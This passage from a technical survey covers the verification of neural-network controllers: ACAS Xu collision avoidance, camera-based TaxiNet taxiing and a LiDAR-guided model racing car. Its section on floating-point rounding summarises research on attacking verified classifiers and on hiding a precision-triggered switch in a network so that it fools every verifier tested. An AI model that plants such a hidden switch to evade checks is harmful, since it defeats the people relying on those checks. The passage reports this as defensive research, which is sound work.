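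The 41 proofs of the first property took about four and a half days of computing in total. Reluplex answered each of eight simpler questions about the same networks in at most 93 seconds, while two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, answered none of them within four hours per question.

The violation of property 8 revealed a real disagreement between a network and the table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away.

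### Why a correct decision can come too late

Property 3 requires the network to order a turn when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead, and the two aircraft are flying nearly head-on at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks do this.

At these speeds, however, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by at least 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they come within the near-collision distance of 500 feet in about 0.7 seconds or less. In that time, even a strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by only about 2 degrees and moves it sideways by about 12 feet, so a near collision is certain whatever advisory the network selects. If the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least five seconds, they will have passed each other by then, so the advisory hardly matters in that case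 either.

The proof is still useful, because a network that did not output a turn advisory here would be obviously faulty. But whether the aircraft collide depends on the advisories in the preceding minute. Similarly, the late-braking car in the first section always braked near the wall but started too late.

Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the work of Jeannin and colleagues on safe advisories in order to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions, but they did not attempt it.

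### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions in every encounter within their operating range. The drone flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, too far for the system to be active. The aircraft stay at the same height in a level encounter, while in the others their vertical separation shrinks to zero.

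The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone makes every turn immediately and exactly. A real system would have to cope with noise, delays and manoeuvring intruders, but it should at least be safe without them.

Bak and Tran make the problem finite by rounding the state before it reaches the network. They divide the possible relative positions, headings and speeds into boxes, and the network receives the centre of the current box instead of the exact state. At the coarsest setting, a box is 500 feet wide in each direction and covers 1.5 degrees of heading and 100 feet per second of each aircraft's speed. A program can then find the advisory for a box by running the network once. Like COOL-MC, the method runs the network without analysing its weights.

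The aircraft still move continuously. The grid affects only the network's inputs, whereas the bouncing ball's grid also replaced the ball's continuous motion.

The search starts from the collisions. There are far fewer of these than possible starting states, and only the relative position matters, so the program can place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. It divides all near collisions into small sets according to the drone's position, its heading, both speeds, the last advisory and the type of encounter. At the coarsest setting this gives

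4 × 240 × 11 × 12 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets.

For each set, the program repeats the following steps:

1. It calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so it can run them backwards.
2. It finds the boxes that this earlier set touches and runs the networks on their centres.
3. It keeps only the boxes where a network selects the advisory that led to the collision. If the earlier set touches nine boxes and the network selects a different advisory in one of them, the search continues from the other eight.

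If no boxes remain, nothing can lead to that set of collisions. If the search reaches a state more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, the rounded system has an unsafe run.

Such a run might exist only because of the rounding, so the program takes a starting state from it and simulates the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, this is a counterexample for the original networks. If they do not, the program makes the boxes smaller and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually ends with either such a counterexample or a proof that some rounded version is safe.

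### Collisions in ideal conditions

The first attempt at a full proof failed. The program usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute on a 128-processor server, and the original networks also allowed the collision.

In the most worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches a drone from behind. The drone is flying at 114 feet per second and is already moving away from the intruder's path. A calculation from the published starting state shows that the two aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone kept flying straight. Instead, when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system orders a right turn. It keeps the drone turning for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, and brings it within 254 feet of the intruder.

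In another case, the system orders a right turn at the first decision after the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still come within about 310 feet of each other. Bak and Tran attribute this to the drone's low speed of 140 feet per second and suggest that the system should start acting at a greater distance. The direction of the turn also seems to be at fault, because a steady weak left turn from the same moment, with the published starting state, would have kept the aircraft more than 2,700 feet apart.

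Both intruders fly at about 650 knots, well above an airliner's usual cruising speed, so these exact encounters would be rare. But they fall within the networks' operating range, and slower intruders can also cause collisions. In one 159-second encounter, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, or about 230 knots. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the angle describing its direction from the drone jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

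These networks are an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults. Bak and Tran also did not test the original table. Some of the faults may come from the table and others from the networks' imperfect copy of it.

### A proof for fast drones

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used boxes that were 250 feet wide and spanned 50 feet per second of each aircraft's speed. The program checked 3.7 million sets of collisions in about 32 minutes and found no way to reach any of them, so the rounded system is safe in the model within this speed range.

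The rounded system was unsafe just below it. Using smaller boxes, Bak and Tran found a collision with the original networks at a drone speed of 964.1 feet per second. The aircraft start at different heights and would lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. The system keeps ordering a right turn until the end, and it looks as though ending the turn a few seconds earlier would have avoided the collision.

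The proof for fast drones does not apply to the original networks. If the network selects a right turn at the centre of a box but a left turn in one corner, a drone in that corner turns right in the rounded system but left with the original network. The left turn may put it on a path that the proof does not cover. Smaller boxes make such mismatches rarer but do not rule them out. The study's published results do not show whether the original networks are safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

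With rounding, a collision is evidence against the original networks if it occurs again in the replay, but a proof of safety applies only to the rounded system. With a sound abstraction, a proof of safety also holds for the original system, though a collision may not occur there.

The simplest fix is to add the rounding to the drone as well, so that the proof covers the controller that flies. In effect, the rounding turns the networks back into a large table, but the drone only has to store the networks. Bak and Tran say that rounding usually makes a controller slightly worse, but they did not measure this for ACAS Xu.

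An alternative is to calculate every advisory a network could select anywhere in a box. According to Bak and Tran, Julian and Kochenderfer did this in 2019 for a simplified system with smaller networks, a drone speed of 200 feet per second and an intruder speed of 185. Their analysis took 227 hours of processor time. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on their server, or roughly two hours of processor time. Their result is weaker, however, because it does not cover the networks without rounding.

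Bak and Tran's proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they can collide between checks. The proof covers all starting distances, so many of these collisions would show up in a run that starts slightly earlier or later, but this is not guaranteed. Enlarging the collision zone, as with the obstacles in the bouncing ball section, would close this gap, but the radius would have to grow from 500 to 1,700 feet, and the system might fail the stricter test. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend their analysis to continuous time.

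### What random simulation finds

Before these proofs, the main evidence for the system came from simulation. The developers simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 10,000. That figure describes the system's overall risk but does not show whether a particular collision came from the noise or the networks.

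Bak and Tran repeated the exercise with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, choosing starting states at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each type of encounter.

| | Level encounters | Other encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest drone speed in any unsafe random run | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
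| Highest drone speed in a collision found by searching backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

For level encounters, even one batch would have shown that the networks are not always safe. For the others, only about one run in 21 million was unsafe, so a single batch would usually have found no unsafe runs, and a developer could easily have concluded that these encounters were safe.

The random runs were also misleading about which encounters are dangerous. In level encounters, every unsafe run had an intruder faster than 900 feet per second and a drone slower than 460. A developer might have concluded that a drone flying at 500 feet per second was safe. The backward search found collisions at much higher drone speeds because it starts from collisions and traces back to the encounters that lead to them, even rare ones.

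### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula computed with unlimited precision. A computer rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the number format and the order of the calculation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. A property proved for the formula can therefore fail when the network runs on a real computer.

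Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack image classifiers. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then searched those small changes for the image closest to causing an error, and altered it by tiny random amounts. This produced images that the network misclassified although the verifier had proved that it would not. They had to find separate images for each software implementation of the network, because each rounds differently.

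These failures occur where two answers are almost tied. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a malicious designer can cause much larger failures. They hid a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch uses a sum like the one above to detect the computer's precision and then changes the network's answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the switch.

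Another of their networks behaves differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. The verifiers detected this switch, but they all missed a subtler version.

Neither study tested the ACAS Xu networks. Nobody designed them to deceive a verifier, so rounding errors would probably change an advisory only where the two best scores are nearly equal. The original proofs still have this gap. Reluplex itself also calculates with rounded numbers. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

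Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers allow for every rounding error, or that designers use networks with simpler arithmetic that avoids the problem. Szász and colleagues add that verification also requires knowing the exact precision and order of operations on the computer that will run the network. Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran do, also helps. Their program runs the networks instead of reasoning about a formula, so its result depends on the networks' actual outputs. For the proof to hold in flight, the drone's computer would have to select the same advisory as the program for every box. The program's geometric calculations could still contain small errors.

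### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks remain a standard test for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list them in the main track of the field's annual competition. They were there again in 2026, when the benchmark consisted of 186 tasks based on the original ten properties, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools had 116 seconds for each task, whereas some of the original calculations took days or never finished.

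The 2026 competition also changed how it checks counterexamples because of the rounding problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other "disproved" it with an input just outside the permitted range. The input must now lie exactly within the range. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

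The networks also appear in other parts of the competition. Two sets of 50 tasks, called isomorphic and monotonic ACAS Xu, were added in 2026 and use a format that can describe several networks at once. Another benchmark, already in the competition in 2025, contains existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, that have been rewritten to be harder to verify while computing the same outputs. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, now uses the competition's ACAS Xu tasks in a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

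Whether a property makes sense for an aircraft hardly matters when comparing verifiers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, tests a method that estimates how often a network violates property 2. The original property is that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. The 2026 paper describes it as requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the best choice, which would mean ordering a turn whenever a slow intruder is more than ten miles away. Two tools can still be compared fairly on the reversed property, but proving that a network satisfies it would be evidence of a fault in the network.

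*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites Reluplex's success on ACAS Xu as a sign that the method could verify real-world networks. This is reasonable as a claim about the size of network Reluplex can handle, but the ten properties provide little evidence about whether a drone would avoid a collision.

Some certification work has moved to similar open-source systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses HCAS and VCAS, which are modelled on early ACAS X prototypes and give horizontal and vertical advisories, respectively. For the original networks, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposes a benchmark that includes the aircraft's motion, with several sets of assumptions, randomly generated test cases and simulation code. To succeed on it, a verifier must show that the aircraft stay apart, which none of the ten original properties requires.

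## Aircraft taxiing by camera: perception errors as a table of probabilities

Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, so a verifier can set a range for each number. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, receives a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, from a camera on the right wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line, and a simple controller uses the two estimates to steer.

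A closed-loop proof would have to cover every image the camera might deliver at every position. Each image consists of 216,000 numbers. Most combinations of those numbers look like noise, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that look like a taxiway. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something simpler, such as a table of the network's errors or a second network that generates the images.

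### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divide the aircraft's position into five cells (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right). The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, and so off the taxiway, or if it points more than 35 degrees away from the line.

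They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and counted how often its estimate fell in each cell. A table that compares true and estimated values this way is called a confusion matrix. The confusion matrix for heading is below, with probabilities in brackets.

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
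| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

TaxiNet chose the correct cell for 70% of headings and 62% of positions.

At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from these probabilities, the controller chooses an action, and the aircraft moves to its next cell. The result is a Markov chain that a model checker can analyse in a fraction of a second. The matrix replaces both the camera and the network, so the size of the network does not affect the analysis.

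Take an aircraft on the centre line that points straight ahead. The estimated position is "centre" with probability 0.842, "left" with probability 0.010 and "right" with probability 0.148. The controller turns right if the estimates are "centre, pointing left", "left, pointing straight" or "left, pointing left". The probability of a right turn is therefore

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.304 ≈ 0.266

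The same calculation gives 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight on, the correct action. After a right turn, the aircraft is in the right-hand cell and points right. It then goes straight on with probability 0.199, which takes it to the far right. From there, it goes straight on again with probability 0.172, which takes it off the taxiway. The probability of leaving the taxiway through these three moves is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.009.

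Păsăreanu and colleagues show the total probabilities only in graphs, but a calculation from their published code gives the following values for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

| Number of moves | Probability of leaving the taxiway | The same with a run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Without the monitor, the probability that the aircraft turns too far within 29 moves is also about 0.25. When the aircraft leaves the taxiway, it goes off the right side about 99% of the time. TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for a left one 30% of the time, and the controller then steers right to correct.

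The run-time monitor checks for patterns in the network's neurons that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees in a separate set of images. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. In the model, the probability of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

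The probabilities in the matrix come from measurements, but the model of the aircraft's motion is simplified. Each action moves the aircraft from one cell to exactly one other, and the model does not specify the aircraft's speed or how long a move takes. The figure of 0.21 is therefore useful for comparing two versions of TaxiNet, but it does not predict how often a real aircraft would leave a taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to validate the model with hardware simulations.

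### When errors persist

The Markov chain draws new estimates at every step regardless of the previous ones, which assumes that errors are independent from step to step once the cell is known. But consecutive pictures from a slowly moving aircraft are nearly identical, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next.

Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway if three estimates in a row are wrong, and one estimate in ten is wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of three wrong estimates in a row at some point in 20 steps is about 0.016. Now suppose that one run in ten takes place in low sun, where 82% of the estimates are wrong, and that only 2% are wrong in other runs. The overall error rate is

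0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1

so the confusion matrix is the same as before. But almost every run in low sun now ends off the taxiway and almost no other run does, so the overall failure probability is about 0.10, six times as high.

Persistent errors would also affect the monitor. If it rejects a picture because of a shadow, the next picture will probably contain the same shadow, so ten rejections in a row could be common.

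TaxiNet makes perception errors. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of an early version in more than 4,000 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

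The failures came from conditions that persisted. The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in dim early-morning light. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated as its own shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations disappeared when Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft veered off completely where another runway crossed its path and hid the markings. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values in the failed cases, the aircraft always met the requirement.

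They then retrained the network on images with more varied weather, times of day and positions. The best version succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%, but it still strayed several metres from the line at the crossing.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how lighting affects the confusion matrix. They split the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and built a matrix for each group. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 499 dark images and mistook it for left in 621.

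The next table gives the highest failure probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the original method with a single matrix, and does not show that the risk in the dark is 18 times the risk in bright light.

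Its average is still about right. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If the lighting never changed during a run, the average failure probability would be at most 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551, or about 0.33. TaxiNet makes so many errors that several in a row would be common even if the errors were independent. In the low-sun example, errors are rarer and their persistence matters much more. The independence assumption is therefore most dangerous when the calculated risk is low, as it would have to be for a system in service.

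Separate matrices for each lighting condition solve only part of the problem, because the model still draws errors independently within each condition. Shadows and runway crossings would need their own matrices, and the modeler would have to anticipate these cases.

### Allowing for differences within a cell

Errors can also persist because a cell contains many positions. The matrix gives every position in a cell the same probability of error, but an aircraft near the edge of the centre cell may be misjudged for as long as it stays there, while one in the middle hardly ever is.

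Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address this with an interval MDP, the kind of model described in the section on the drone in wind. Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. For each range of distances, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the network detects the obstacle. They then fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within that range.

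In one test case, the detection probability falls from 0.50 at 35 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. If the data gave an interval of 0.42 to 0.46 for the cell covering that range, the method would widen it to about 0.30 to 0.58. The proof assumes that the detection curve changes at least as much within each cell as the true probability does.

The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. The model used 181,000 images from runs at constant speed. In 500 separate test runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed 330 times, so its true probability of stopping safely was about one in three. The calculated range included this value for every cell size. Without the extra widening, the range included it only for small cells. A model with single estimates instead of intervals never produced a range that included it.

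The intervals cover persistent errors only if the detection probability stays within them regardless of what happened earlier in the run. An average over bright and dark images does not guarantee this.

### Guarantees for a whole run

Conformal prediction can avoid the independence assumption within a run. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain the basic method in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. Given K measured errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A new error will be no larger than this value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 99 errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

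The method requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it needs no formula for them. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Successive errors within a run usually are not, but whole runs can be, so an engineer can record 99 runs and keep only the largest error from each. With a probability of at least 95%, the error at every step of a new run will then be no larger than the 95th smallest of these values, even if a shadow persists throughout.

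One could instead calculate a separate bound for each step and divide the permitted failure probability among the bounds. For 100 steps, each bound would be allowed a failure probability of only 0.0005, which would require at least 1,999 recorded runs.

Given a bound on the estimation error, ordinary reachability analysis can compute every state the system might enter. A single bound for all states is often too loose, because one difficult position can determine it. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore describes a way to calculate separate bounds for different regions of the state space. On Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, these bounds gave significantly smaller sets of reachable states than time-dependent bounds. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic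 Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to multidimensional regions and applied it to a model racing car with laser sensors.

The 95% is an average over all runs, so it can hide a dangerous condition just as a single confusion matrix can. If one run in ten is in low sun, the bound could fail in half of those runs and still hold in 95% overall, provided it holds in all the rest. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in the recorded runs, so an airport that records only in summer has no guarantee for low winter sun.

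### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, keep the images but generate them with a neural network. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, the first author of the Reluplex paper.) The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Its output goes directly into the network that estimates position and heading. Together, the two networks have only four inputs, so a verifier can give each input a range.

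They divided position and heading into 128 ranges each, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated limits on the steering angle across all positions and headings in the cell and all images the generator could produce for them. A program then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. The result is a sound abstraction, but of an aircraft that sees the generator's images instead of the real runway.

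For this system, the analysis proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error stays on it. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for some aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, probably because they have too little room to turn.

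The proof does not require errors to be independent. It allows for the worst image at every step, even if the same image recurs, but it covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 X-Plane images from one 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for future work. If no training image showed a long shadow or a crossing runway, the generator is unlikely to produce one.

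The researchers measured how well the generator covers the training images by finding the closest image it can draw to each one. This identified a weak alternative generator that missed many of the centre-line dashes. But the measure cannot detect conditions absent from the training images. Even a close match does not guarantee that the network's estimate will be the same, because a small change in an image can sometimes alter a network's output considerably.

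Katz and colleagues also verified a much smaller network than the one Păsăreanu and colleagues studied. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that Katz and colleagues shrank the colour images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and replaced the original generator with a simpler copy to make verification feasible.

Generators have since become smaller and more accurate. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained one whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a known range of conditions. Their smallest version, with 50,000 parameters, had an average pixel error of 0.037 on new taxiing images, compared with 0.041 for the original generator, which had 2.76 million parameters. Their largest version reduced the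 error to 0.032. They did not repeat the taxiing proof, which others had already reproduced.

They focused on an emergency braking task, in which a car with a camera must stop before an obstacle. They divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell is "unsafe" in the table if the program found at least one failed run from it.

| Images and method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
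|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier generator and verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, earlier generator, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator and verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells. For the colour task, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify.

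A verifier can now settle every case in the grey version of the task, but the result applies only to images the generator produces. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces. Their next steps include training on images from real cameras.

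## A small racing car: verified controllers on real hardware

Driving a verified machine is the most direct way to test whether its model was accurate enough. In *Case Study* (2019), Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania trained neural networks to steer a small car through a hallway. They tried to prove each network safe in a continuous model, then drove the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions.

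The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car widely used in research. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but in this study it ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. The network turned each scan directly into a steering angle.

### The car and its sensor as equations

Racetrack moves a car in jumps between squares, while this study started from equations of motion. Let x and y be the car's position, v its speed, θ its heading and δ the steering angle. With the constants that the researchers measured for their car, the rates of change are

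x′ = v · cos θ

y′ = v · sin θ

v′ = 1.633 · (2.4 − v)

θ′ = v · tan δ / 0.45

A car starting from rest reaches 95% of its top speed in just under two seconds. The network can steer at most 15 degrees either way, so the tightest circle has a radius of 0.45 / tan 15°, or about 1.7 metres. The equations ignore sideways slip, which is small at low speeds. Ivanov and colleagues found that leaving it out did not significantly change the model's predictions.

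A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The model treats any distance above 5 metres as 5 metres, because the researchers' LiDAR unit was unreliable beyond that. Because the walls are straight, a ray at an angle φ to the shortest line to a wall gives a reading of d / cos φ, where d is the distance to the wall along that shortest line.

This formula makes some ray readings very sensitive to the car's heading. For a wall 1 metre away, a ray at 75 degrees reads 3.86 metres and a ray at 76 degrees reads 4.13 metres. If a verifier can only narrow the heading to a one-degree range, this reading is uncertain by 27 centimetres. The reading from a ray that points almost straight at the wall hardly changes with heading.

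Near a turn, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and each wall has its own formula. The verifier must then follow both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, had already verified a LiDAR-guided robot, using a finite abstraction that divides the floor into regions according to how the readings depend on position. But their LiDAR always pointed in the same direction, whereas the racing car's LiDAR rotates with the car.

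### What the verifier proved

The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds. This takes it round a right-angled turn and about halfway down the next hallway. The safety property is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

The researchers used their own tool, which they had introduced in *Verisig* (2018). It turns the neural network into differential equations, so that one program can analyse the network and the car together. Suppose a neuron receives the input s and applies the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Define g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−st)). Then

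g′ = s · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2

and at t = 1, g equals the neuron's output. A similar equation works for the tanh function in the car's networks.

The existing program Flow\* then does a reachability analysis, as JuliaReach did for the bouncing ball. It describes each set of reachable states with a polynomial and an error interval. For example, it could replace sin x with x ± 0.0002 for x between −0.1 and 0.1. The network makes ten decisions per second, and the sets also cover the motion between them, so the proof has no gap there, unlike the proofs for the bouncing ball and ACAS Xu.

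The error intervals grow as the calculation proceeds, and wide intervals can cause false alarms. To keep them narrow, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 centimetres and verified each one separately. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. For the controllers they verified in 2019, each piece typically took one to two and a half hours. About a tenth of that time went on the network and the rest on the car and its LiDAR.

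The researchers trained twelve controllers that used 21 of the LiDAR's rays. They trained six with a learning algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later version designed to make training more stable. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The training reward penalised sharp steering on straight sections, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

The researchers used four more controllers to test how many rays Verisig could handle. It verified 98 of the 100 pieces for a small network with 41 rays, and the researchers stopped the runs for the other two after 24 hours. It failed on a larger network with 41 rays and on both networks with 61. The practical limit was therefore about 40 rays, or less than 4% of a full scan.

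### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The real hallway contained reflective surfaces, which can disturb a LiDAR. Each of the twelve 21-ray controllers drove the car ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The verified property requires the car to stay 0.3 metres away from the walls, so some of the safe runs may have violated it.

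The study has two versions, a draft from October 2019 and the published paper from April 2020. The published paper reports proofs for three more controllers and a different hardware result for one controller.

| Controller | Verified in 2019 draft | Verified in 2020 paper | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
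| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | No | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | No | Yes | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | No | Yes | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | No | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
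| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 (draft), 5 of 10 (paper) |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | No | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. With them uncovered, the draft reports 76 safe runs and the published paper reports 72. Neither version compares verified and unverified controllers directly, but the rows add up to the following totals.

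| Controllers | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft: 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 2019 draft: 5 unverified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| 2020 paper: 10 verified | 90 of 100 (90%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| 2020 paper: 2 unverified | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

### Did verification predict safe driving?

Both versions conclude that, in the covered hallway, the verification result was "strongly correlated with safe performance". If this means that verified controllers drove more safely than unverified ones, the totals do not support it. In the draft, verified controllers succeeded in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from about 9 percentage points in favour of the unverified controllers to 12 points in favour of the verified ones.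 Reliably detecting a difference between 90% and 95% would take more than 400 runs per group.

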